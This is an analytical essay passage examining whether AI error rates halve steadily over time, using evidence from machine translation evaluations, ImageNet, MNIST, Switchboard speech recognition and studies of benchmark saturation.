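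BLEU is still reasonably good at ranking systems. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs shared tasks in which research groups compare their systems on new texts, and one of these tasks compares automatic scores with human judgments. *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent's report on its translation models, reproduces results from the 2026 task. A variant of BLEU scored 0.885 for agreement with human judges on whole systems, compared with 0.924 for the best entry. It did much worse on individual passages, scoring 0.566 compared with 0.736 for the top-ranked entry. However, even a correct ranking gives little information about how far apart the systems are in quality. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) add in *Last Translation Benchmark* that scores based on overlapping words agree less with human judgment as translations improve, so BLEU is least reliable near human level.

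### A jump at Google in 2016

For six language pairs, Google also had people fluent in both languages rate translations by its old production system, its new one and human translators. The raters saw the three translations of each sentence side by side. On the 0–6 scale, 2 meant that a translation kept some of the meaning but missed significant parts, 4 that it kept most of the meaning but might contain grammar mistakes, and 6 that it was perfect. Each language pair had 500 sentences, sampled at random from Wikipedia and news sites.

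| Language pair | Old system | New system | Human | Share of gap closed | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 3.0 |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 1.5 |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 1.3 |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 1.4 |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 2.6 |
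| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 1.3 |

For Chinese to English, the old system was 0.942 points behind the human translators (4.636 − 3.694) and the new one was 0.373 points behind (4.636 − 4.263). The new system thus closed 60% of the gap, which is log2(0.942/0.373) = 1.34 halvings.

Google called this a roughly 60% reduction in translation errors, but the raters did not count errors. The figure is the reduction in the gap between the mean ratings of machine and human translations. The gap to the perfect score of 6 fell from 2.306 to 1.737 points, which is a 25% reduction, or 0.4 halvings.

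With a halving time of three years, 1.34 halvings would take four years, but Google's users received all of that progress at once when the company replaced one system with another. This is compatible with steady halving if such replacements come at regular intervals and each closes a similar share of the gap. The results would then form a staircase along a straight line on the logarithmic plot. One replacement is not enough to tell whether the next will close as large a share or come as soon. It is also not enough to calculate a halving time, which depends on how long the new system took to develop. For Chinese to English, the halving time would be 1.5 years if the work took two years, and 7.5 years if it took ten.

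The same change of method also produced between 1.3 and 3.0 halvings, depending on the languages. Chance probably explains part of this range. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two means of 500 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.13 points (two standard errors). The remaining gap for English to Spanish, 0.076 points, could then be anything from zero to about a third of the original gap. Gaps become harder to measure as machines approach human level, because each further halving requires four times as many ratings for the same relative precision.

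Ratings from different evaluations cannot be compared directly, even when one company collects them on the same scale. In the first evaluation, human translations from English into French received 4.82 points. In the second, which used different texts, they received 5.50 and the new machine received 5.30. The machine scored below human translators in both evaluations, but comparing its 5.30 with the earlier human score of 4.82 would suggest that it had passed them by a wide margin.

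In reporting how close its translations had come to human level, Google cautioned that the sentences were relatively simple and isolated from their context, and that raters did not always fully understand them. It left longer texts for later research.

### Parity in sentences and in documents

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its latest neural system had matched human translators on news translated from Chinese into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) evaluated the system on news texts from WMT's 2017 task. They found its quality on par with that of professional translators and significantly better than that of non-professionals recruited online. The system had therefore either just reached human level or already passed it, depending on which group is used as the baseline.

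Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the claim five months later by showing raters entire documents as well as single sentences. The raters compared human and machine translations in pairs and chose the better one, separately for adequacy (how well it conveys the content) and for fluency. They preferred the human translations more strongly when they judged documents.

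Some translation errors can't be seen in a single sentence. Chinese often omits the subject, for example, so a translator into English has to supply "he", "she" or "they". The wrong pronoun can look right until the reader compares it with the previous sentence. Translating a company's name two ways in the same document is a similar error. Läubli and colleagues argued that such errors become decisive as machine translation improves, because more obvious errors disappear first.

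The gap is hard to track over time because its size depends on whether judges see single sentences or whole documents. If researchers judge sentences until the gap disappears and then switch to documents, it reopens even though no machine has become worse. If they judge documents throughout, they count errors that sentence-level judges would have missed, and the gap closes later. The two series can have different halving times as well as different end dates. Claims of parity continued regardless, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examines those from WMT's 2019 task.

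### Human translators in the 2025 comparison

By 2025 WMT's judges were seeing whole documents, and machines still did well. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings for 16 language pairs, with about 19 translations compared for each. For most pairs, annotators read passages of typically about 100 words, marked every error as minor or major, then scored each passage from 0 to 100. To make the test harder, the organisers used software to select difficult documents from news, social media and speech, then had people rate the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

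The table covers the 13 pairs that annotators scored in this way and for which a human translation was available.

| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 12.9 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 7.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 6.3 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 5.5 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 4.2 |
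| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 3.0 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 2.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2.3 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |

For two other pairs, Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean, the annotators used a different method, scoring translations by weighted errors. The human translations scored highest on both, although for Korean their lead over the best two machines was too small to be statistically reliable. Across all 15 pairs, machines scored higher than the human translation on nine. The best system was usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google.

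If these human translations are a fair baseline, the gap to human level did not halve steadily for the nine pairs, because a gap that keeps halving never closes. The distance to a perfect score may still have halved steadily.

It is unclear how fair the human baseline is. WMT's translators are professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues point out that their work may not be edited as much as a published book or a sworn translation. The annotators may also have had stylistic preferences that favoured machine translations. Scores from different annotators for the same English-to-Chinese passages correlated at only 0.23, and the paper lists just one annotator each for Czech to German and English to Czech.

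In Tencent's report, ten annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of their scores for one translation averaged 15.6 points. WMT25 collected around 400 ratings per system for each language pair. If its annotators varied as much and independently of one another, two standard errors of the difference between a machine and a human translator would be 2.2 points. WMT's own test compares systems passage by passage, which removes some of this variation, but leads of two or three points are still not large.

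A second annotation of the Serbian translations further supports the machine's lead. A translation researcher found that the official annotators had missed some obviously wrong words and marked correct passages as errors. The researcher re-annotated nine translations of 40 documents, marking especially idiomatic passages as well as errors. These passages made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's, and the official scores may have underrated the human translation. Gemini still had fewer errors and a higher overall score.

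### Automatic judges after BLEU

Researchers have largely replaced BLEU with neural networks trained to predict human ratings and with language models that grade translations directly. These measures agree with human ratings more closely than BLEU does, but developers can train translation systems to score well on them. At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a Tencent system, ranked first on a combination of such measures for all but one of the language pairs. Human raters usually placed it behind the best systems, and they gave it 3.2 out of 100 in Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the rankings differed because Tencent had trained the system with similar measures. Another, simpler explanation for the Egyptian Arabic result is that many systems produced standard Arabic instead, an error that some of the measures miss because they don't take the target language into account.

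Two automatic grading methods can also give very different measurements of the same improvement. *Hy-MT3* compares Tencent's latest model with its predecessor on 33 widely used languages. For translations to and from Chinese, Tencent's own grading method puts the older model 9.6 points below a perfect score and the newer one 5.9 points below, a reduction of 38%. On GEMBA, another method in which a language model grades translations, the gap shrinks by only 3%, from 9.6 to 9.3 points. If each new generation of the model reduced the gap by the same percentage, the gap would halve after 1.4 generations on Tencent's method and after 20 on GEMBA.

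### Literary text and languages with little data

Literary text, long considered the hardest to translate, received the highest scores at WMT25. The best system for English to Estonian, for instance, scored 96.8 on literature and 71.0 on speech. Kocmi and colleagues doubt that fiction has become easy, because they selected difficult passages for news, social media and speech but not for literature, and because marking errors can give a high score to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice. The English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from the fan fiction website Archive of Our Own, so the result is weak evidence of how well machines translate a demanding novel.

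The Maasai results show that a closed gap can be misleading. Maasai is spoken in Kenya and is one of the two languages with the least training data in the comparison. The best system scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, so the machine had overtaken people by the definition used for the other pairs. But Kocmi and colleagues call the quality of Maasai translation largely unusable, and systems often answered in Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. A professional translator's score below 10 suggests a problem with the reference or the ratings, and the annotators' scores correlated at only 0.17.

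Machine translation can score well even for a language with little training data. The best machine translation for Bhojpuri, one such language from northern India, received 94.9 points. Icelandic has far fewer speakers than Bhojpuri but more training data, and its human translators scored almost 10 points higher than Gemini and almost 20 higher than the next-best machine.

Progress on such languages can depend on a developer's decision to include them. Tencent increased the number of languages its models covered from 38 to 102 between two generations, both described in 2026. On 64 less widely used languages paired with Chinese, the distance to a perfect score fell from 36.1 to 8.5 points (2.1 halvings) by Tencent's method and from 33.6 to 13.4 (1.3 halvings) by GEMBA. These automatic scores are weak evidence of quality, but the jump resembles Google's in 2016. Much of it probably came from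 adding the languages to the training data. The average gap across many languages can therefore shrink smoothly even if the gap for each language stays the same for years and then drops suddenly.

### Hard examples in 2026

Translation systems with high average scores still make some elementary errors. Zouhar and colleagues give the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word for "nurses" when translating it into Czech, although the record makes clear that both are men.

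The *Last Translation Benchmark* contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, submitted by volunteers between May and September 2026. For each example, the contributor wrote a source text, a correct translation and one or more rules stating what a translation must get right. To qualify, an example had to make most of the roughly ten systems on the submission website break at least one rule, while the human translation had to pass. A second speaker of the languages also reviewed each example. A language model checks new translations against the rules.

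The researchers ran 29 models on a selection of 911 texts. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 37% to 44% of the examples, depending on which language model checked the rules. Lara, Translated's model, passed 1% to 5%, although professionals in the company's own test had accepted most of the newest version's translations without changes. These pass rates do not describe ordinary use, because the contributors looked for texts that machines get wrong and the human translations passed by design. But models that the contributors never saw also did badly, so the examples do not just expose quirks of a few systems.

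The size of the gap depended heavily on the judge.

| Judge | Human translation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who did not see the rules | 81.4 | 77.0 | 4.4 |
| People who saw the rules | 90.8 | 68.1 | 22.7 |
| Language model giving a general quality score | 78.3 | 83.3 | −5.0 |
| Language model checking the rules | 99.1 | 43.8 | 55.3 |

The first two rows come from 22 annotators who rated a sample of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. Showing them the rules made the gap five times as large, enough to undo more than two halvings. The language model in the last two rows, Google's Gemma 4, rated the machine's translation higher when used as a general judge, perhaps because a model that misses the men's record when translating is likely to miss it when grading. The rules, however, may overstate the gap, since the people who wrote them also wrote the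 human translations.

Most of these failures happen because the models don't notice the problem. When Zouhar and colleagues included the rules in the instructions to several language models, their average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it rose only to 13%.

### Whether any series of ratings can test the claim

No published series of human ratings is long and consistent enough to test steady halving. WMT has the longest record, with annual events since 2006, but its organisers have repeatedly changed what they measure. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) introduced the present practice of marking errors before scoring. In 2025 the organisers began to select difficult texts. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the 2026 findings with the subtitle "Contrastive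 Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", so the method changed again. In a contrastive evaluation, annotators see several translations of the same text together.

The organisers have good reasons for these changes. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found 22 systems within 8 points of each other on a standard Chinese-to-English test, too close for the test to separate them well. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a model by the Canadian company Cohere, describes an expanded version of the 2024 WMT test as mostly "solved" and much easier than the 2026 one. Keeping an old test would keep scores comparable from year to year, but it would measure hardly any of the remaining gap.

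The human baseline is changing too. For 2026, WMT encouraged its translators to edit machine output instead of translating from scratch, and planned to have no human translation for many language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that FACET, an automatic judge, gave the edited translations an average rank of 1.3 among all entries, compared with 13 for translations from scratch. Without human ratings, nobody can tell whether the edited translations are better or merely suit the automatic judge. If they are better, the gap to human level will have widened in 2026 because translators edited machine output.

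Scores from separate evaluations are not calibrated to each other. The remedy Zouhar and colleagues describe is to have the same annotators rate old and new systems together. WMT25 did this on a small scale for three languages by including NLLB, a translation model Meta released in 2022.

| English to | NLLB (2022) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Human | Halvings of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
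| Icelandic | 24.1 | 77.6 | 87.5 | 1.8 |
| Serbian | 53.5 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 3.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 75.6 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 2.3 |

Over roughly three years, this gives halving times of 1.7 years for Icelandic, 1.0 for Serbian and 1.3 for Bhojpuri. The true times were probably longer, because NLLB may not have been the best system of 2022 for these languages and it failed to translate some passages at WMT25. More importantly, measurements from only two dates always fit a constant rate. Testing whether the rate stayed constant would require archived systems from several more years, rated by the same people on the same new texts.

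## Error rates in image and speech recognition

Image recognition is a better test of steady halving than translation ratings are. Every year from 2010 to 2017, research groups competed to classify photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of over 14 million images. The organisers used the same classification data for the last six competitions. Speech researchers have also shared a test since 2000, a set of recorded telephone conversations.

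### ImageNet from 2010 to 2017

The systems had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "red fox" and "water bottle". Each photograph had one official label, but a system could guess up to five categories. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the guesses matches the label. The rule allows several guesses because many photographs show several objects and the label names only one.

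The winning error rates up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014). Those for 2015 and 2016 come from ImageNet's results pages for those years, and the 2017 rate comes from *ILSVRC2017 overview* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). All are for systems trained only on the data the competition provided.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in points | Halvings since the year before | Halving time at that pace |
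|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 | 7.8 years |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 1.5 years |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 4.7 | 0.48 | 2.1 years |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.1 | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.90 | 1.1 years |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 3.9 years |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.41 | 2.4 years |

Over the seven years the error halved 3.6 times, or once every 1.9 years on average, but the halving time for single years ranged from 1.1 to 7.8 years. A straight line on a logarithmic plot accounts for 98% of the variation in the eight results. This does not show that the halving was steady, because when a series falls more than twelvefold, a line can fit it closely even if the pace varies a great deal.

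The years from 2012 are the most comparable, because the organisers had changed the categories twice before then. ImageNet (2017) confirms that the classification data stayed the same through the final competition. The error rate halved every 1.7 years on average in this period, but progress slowed from one halving every 1.4 years up to 2015 to one every 3.0 years after that. Chance cannot explain the slowdown, because with 100,000 test photographs, sampling variation changes an error rate of 3% by only about 0.1 percentage points in either direction (two standard errors).

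The categories and the winning method both changed in 2012, when the error rate fell sharply. Earlier winners had used hand-designed image features, while the 2012 winner, a team from the University of Toronto, trained a neural network with 60 million parameters. The other teams' results show that the method was responsible for the fall. The Xerox team that had won in 2011 with 25.8% got 27.1% in 2012, still using older methods, and the runner-up got 26.2%. The new categories were therefore no easier, and the older methods had practically stopped improving. Extrapolating from the 2010 and 2011 results would have given an expected error of about 24% in 2012.

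After 2012 almost every team switched to neural networks, and many more teams took part. Park and colleagues count 29 entries in 2012 and 172 in 2016. The rapid halving in these years thus came from both a new method and a sixfold increase in attempts to improve it.

In the same competition's second task, a system also had to draw a box around the object. The error on this task fell from 34.2% in 2012 to 6.2% in 2017, halving every 2.0 years on average, but progress was uneven. The halving time was 4.6 years from 2012 to 2014 and 3.7 years from 2015 to 2017. Between those periods, the error dropped from 25.3% in 2014 to 9.0% in 2015. That drop was about one and a half halvings, or about 60% of the total progress on a logarithmic scale. Classification error fell fairly steadily in the same competition and on the same photographs, so a fairly steady rate on one task does not imply a steady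 rate on a closely related one.

### How the choice of scale reversed a verdict

In her 2017 review of progress in AI, Sarah Constantin claimed that image recognition was slowing down. Accuracy had risen sharply in 2012 and then levelled off, which she suggested was an S-shaped curve. According to the review's correction, the negative logarithm of the error had risen roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012 when neural networks arrived.

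The size of the slowdown in the competition results depends on the scale used. The winning error rate fell by 9.8 percentage points from 2012 to 2014 and by 3.7 points from 2014 to 2016, a slowdown of 62%. The same declines equal 1.30 and 1.15 halvings, a slowdown of only 11%.

Both calculations are correct, but they have different uses. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many mistakes better systems prevent. In sorting a million photographs, the first two years of progress would have prevented 98,000 mistakes and the next two 37,000. Testing for steady halving requires the logarithm of the error rate. Constantin's first chart showed accuracy instead, so it could not have distinguished a real slowdown from steady progress.

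Her correction does not establish a constant rate either. Her series ended in 2016, after only one year of slow progress, and progress in 2017 was also slower than in any year from 2012 to 2015.

### One person's 5.1%

The human baseline for ImageNet comes from a small experiment by Russakovsky and colleagues. They built a web page that showed a test photograph next to a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who had practised.

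The first annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more with a top-5 error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same photographs. The second annotator practised on only 100, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. The 5.1% became the standard figure for human performance, although AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* warns that it represents a single person.

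Machines passed this figure in February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%. The paper described this as, to its authors' knowledge, the first published result to surpass humans on the task. The lead of 0.16 points is well within the uncertainty of the human figure, which is about 1.1 points in either direction for 1,500 photographs. The winning error later that year, 3.57%, was more clearly below this annotator's.

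The crossing date depends on the human baseline, as the formula in the first section predicts. The 2013 winner had already beaten the second annotator. Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated the two annotators' joint error rate by counting a photograph as correct if either of them got it right. The joint rate was 2.4% on the 204 photographs that both had labelled, and no winning system beat it until 2017. Each of these baselines is a little less than half of the one before, and each step delays the crossing by about two years, roughly one halving time. The comparison is approximate because the 204 photographs were somewhat easier than average. GoogLeNet's error rate on them was only 4.9%.

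A better-prepared person could probably have beaten the 5.1% error rate, because the baseline measures memory for a long list of categories as well as vision. About 37% of the first annotator's errors involved closely related categories, such as some of the more than 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not knowing that a category existed. Without these two groups, the error rate would have been about 2%. An expert on dogs might have avoided many errors of the first kind, and more practice might have prevented many of the second.

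GoogLeNet and the annotator failed on different photographs. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, while none of the annotator's did. GoogLeNet also had trouble with drawings, toys and filtered photographs. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* therefore cautioned that its result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

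The gap between the ImageNet error rate and the 5.1% human baseline did not halve steadily. It was 11.3 percentage points in 2012, 6.6 in 2013 and 1.6 in 2014, so the halving time shortened from 1.3 years to about six months, and in 2015 the gap disappeared. The ImageNet series can support the claim of steady halving only for the distance to a perfect score.

### Wrong labels as an error floor

Some of ImageNet's official labels are wrong, so a system that identifies a photograph correctly can be marked as making an error. This puts a floor under the measured error rate, which can make steady progress look like a slowdown.

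Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 wrong labels among their 1,500 photographs, or 0.3%, but later audits found far more. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 photographs of the validation set, which researchers use to check their systems outside the official test, and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, and the annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A third of the photographs showed objects from several of the 1,000 categories, and 3.8% showed none.

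The estimates differ partly because auditors define errors differently. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked experts to review a sample. The experts found problems with 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the others. But in more than half of the unflagged problem cases, the label was correct and another category also applied. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists an estimate of about 20% for the validation set, based on the same method.

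None of these percentages can be the lowest possible error rate in the competition, because the 2017 winner's was lower, at 2.25%. A system allowed five guesses can name both snakes. It can also learn to repeat the mistakes, because the training data contains similar mistakes.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gave 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels one guess at each photograph in the validation set. All 66 missed the same 3.8% of photographs, and an audit found that 61% of those had a wrong label. About 2.3% of all photographs were therefore both mislabelled and missed by every classifier, while the audit found 11.1% mislabelled overall. So for roughly four out of five wrong labels, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the official label.

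Volkov and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Scoring with the corrected labels raised the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%, compared with 5–6% for general models that process both text and images, probably because the general models had learned fewer of the dataset's mistakes. But the new scoring also accepts any of several valid labels, so some of the gain comes from more lenient rules.

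The floor for top-5 error must be lower than these one-guess figures, but whether progress slowed after 2015 depends on exactly how low it is. The next table shows the winning errors minus several possible floors.

| Assumed floor | Halving time, 2012–2015 | Halving time, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.3% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.5% | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 2.0% | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |

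If the error floor is 0.3%, as the organisers estimated, the slowdown remains. With a floor of 1.5% it almost disappears, and with 2.0% it becomes a slight acceleration. The audits covered the validation set and mostly concern single guesses, so they do not establish which floor is right. The competition results are therefore compatible with steady halving after 2012, but they cannot confirm it.

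Wrong labels also make up a growing share of the error as systems improve, until the remaining error mostly reflects the quality of the benchmark's labels. In Guo's data, 28% of the photographs that one standard network misclassified had a wrong label, compared with 61% of those that all 66 classifiers missed. Only 204 photographs, or 0.4% of the validation set, had a correct label, showed a single labelled object and were still misclassified by all 66. Vasudevan and colleagues examined the mistakes of leading models in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) and, by Guo's account, found that roughly half were not genuine.

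### Handwritten digits

MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, is a simpler test with a longer history. Constantin's review lists the best error as 0.7% to 0.8% in 1998, 0.4% within 5 years, 0.23% within 15 and 0.21% within 20. She concluded that the first halving took 5 years and the second 20, but her figures give at most 15 years for the second, because the error had already reached 0.4% after the first 5.

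Even 15 years is probably too long, because *Classification datasets results*, a list of published benchmark results, dates the 0.21% result to a 2013 conference. By that date, the second halving took about ten years. From a starting error of 0.75%, the halving time was 5.5 years until 2003 and 10.8 years between 2003 and 2013. Progress slowed in proportional as well as absolute terms, so unlike the ImageNet results, these do not show a steady rate on a logarithmic scale.

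However, the error counts are so small that a few unavoidable errors would change the verdict. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so an error rate of 0.21% is 21 images, two fewer than at 0.23%. If 15 of the images were unusable, for instance, the removable errors would have fallen from 60 to 25 to 6, with halving times of 4.0 and 4.9 years. An analyst would have to inspect the images to establish how many are mislabelled or illegible.

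### Telephone conversations before and after neural networks

In a NIST evaluation in 2000, a University of Cambridge system had a word error rate of about 19% on Switchboard recordings of calls between strangers, compared with about 50% for telephone conversations in the mid-1990s. The recordings used in the evaluation became a standard test.

Progress then nearly stopped. In 2011 an older type of recogniser still got 17.1% of words wrong after training on 2,000 hours of speech. That year, researchers at Microsoft replaced the part of the recogniser that matches sounds to units of speech with a deep neural network. With only 309 hours of training speech, this lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 16.1%, slightly below that of the older recogniser trained on more than six times as much speech.

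| Period | Word error rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s to 2000 | About 50% to 19% | About 4 years |
| 2000 to 2011, older methods | 19% to 17% | Several decades |
| 2011 to 2017, neural networks | 16.1% to 5.1% | 3.6 years |

The first row is the least certain, because the test recordings changed. From 1995 to 2017, the error rate fell about tenfold, halving every 6.7 years on average. No one measuring progress during that period would have seen this average rate. An analyst in 2000 would have predicted much faster progress than followed, and one in 2010 might have concluded that machines could not learn to recognize conversational speech well.

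A tenfold drop in the error rate on the Switchboard speech recognition benchmark took about 22 years. It would have taken less than seven at the rate that Cole and colleagues reported in 1995.

### Two human error rates for the same recordings

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached human parity on Switchboard, with a word error rate of 5.9%. The company had sent the recordings to professional transcribers, whose error rate was also 5.9%. IBM disputed this baseline in March 2017. It had arranged a more careful transcription and found a human error rate of 5.1%, slightly better than its latest system's 5.5%. Microsoft reached 5.1% in August 2017.

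On Switchboard the stricter baseline delayed parity by only ten months. The two companies' human baselines differed much more on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives that belongs to the same evaluation. Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3%, and IBM's best transcriber had one of 6.8%. At a halving time of 3.6 years, using IBM's baseline instead of Microsoft's would delay parity by 2.6 years. IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3%, which was better than Microsoft's human baseline but well short of IBM's.

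Transcribers can disagree about hesitations, half-spoken words and mumbled phrases, so the reference transcript is partly a matter of judgment. As with ImageNet's labels, this puts a lower limit on the measured error. It also makes the human baseline depend on how closely the transcribers follow the conventions of whoever wrote the reference.

### Meetings and accents

Parity on Switchboard did not carry over to other kinds of speech, as the 2017 post *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* pointed out. Nvidia reported that Canary-Qwen, a speech model it released in July 2025, had an error rate of about 1.6% on clear audiobook recordings, but about 10% on meetings and on company earnings calls with speakers from many countries.

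The gap between the error rates for audiobooks and meetings is about 2.7 halvings, or almost ten years of progress at the pace of improvement on Switchboard after 2011. Even the meeting test is easier than many real meetings, because each participant wore a headset microphone. A recogniser with only one microphone on the table must also separate the voices of people who talk at the same time.

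## The shape of progress across many benchmarks

The error rate on ImageNet fell fairly evenly after 2012, while Switchboard's hardly moved for a decade and then dropped quickly. Two benchmarks are too few to show which pattern is typical. Researchers have sorted the progress curves of hundreds of benchmarks by shape. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single index, which has risen along a nearly straight line since late 2024. Under the index's statistical model, this means that the odds of error on every benchmark halve at regular intervals, but that conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

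### Three shapes of curve

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. The data come from a July 2022 snapshot of Papers With Code, a website that gathered published benchmark results, so the study describes an earlier generation of systems.

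For each benchmark, they traced how the best result to date changed over time. They kept only curves with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which have several scores. They then sorted the curves into three clusters using a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar items.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
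| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Before sorting the curves, Ott and colleagues rescaled them all to the same height and length. This let them compare the shapes of very different scores, but it removed the distance to the end point, so a curve that stops at 60% accuracy can look the same as one that stops at 99%. They would have preferred to set a realistic floor and ceiling for each benchmark by hand, but the information needed to do so did not exist for most of them.

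A benchmark whose error halves steadily could fall into either of the first two clusters. If the error halves only once over the whole period, 59% of the improvement in accuracy comes in the first half, which looks like continuous growth. If it halves six times, 89% comes in the first half, which looks like early saturation. The sizes of these two clusters are therefore not evidence for or against a constant rate of halving.

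If errors halve steadily, accuracy gains are largest at the start and shrink from then on, so steady halving cannot produce a burst, where the curve is flat first and steep later. About a fifth of the curves show bursts, so they cannot have followed steady halving over their full length. A logistic curve can produce all three shapes, depending on which part of it the results cover.

Some of the bursts may come from missing records. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers on 20 benchmarks and estimated that Papers With Code contained only about a third of the papers with record results. If the missing results lie in the middle of a series, a gradual rise looks like a long pause followed by a jump. They also list three possible reasons for a flat curve: methods stop improving, researchers lose interest in the benchmark, or scores reach its ceiling. Readers can't tell which of these happened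 from the shape of the curve.

### Saturation in 60 language benchmarks

A newer study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers 60 text-only benchmarks of the kind that developers now use for language models. The researchers reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and selected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them. They then added widely cited benchmarks from the research literature and others to fill gaps in the sample.

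They call a benchmark saturated when its best models score too close together to tell apart and are near its ceiling. Their saturation index compares the spread of the top five scores with the statistical uncertainty:

S = e^(−(Δ/SE)²)

Δ is the difference between the best score and the fifth-best, and SE is the standard error of that difference. The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

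They also tested six ideas about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference, but the sample has only 4 private benchmarks |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | More of them are saturated, but they are also older (48.9 months on average, compared with 32.9) |
| Human-written benchmarks resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Expert-curated benchmarks are less saturated at similar ages; synthetic ones are too new to judge |
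| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than free answers | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | Older ones are somewhat more saturated; citations add nothing significant once age is taken into account |
| Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference |

A benchmark's age has surprisingly little effect on whether it is saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If all benchmarks started with a similar gap and models closed it at the same steady rate, far more of the oldest benchmarks would be saturated than of the newest. Newer benchmarks must therefore differ from older ones in how fast models improve on them, how hard they were at launch, or both.

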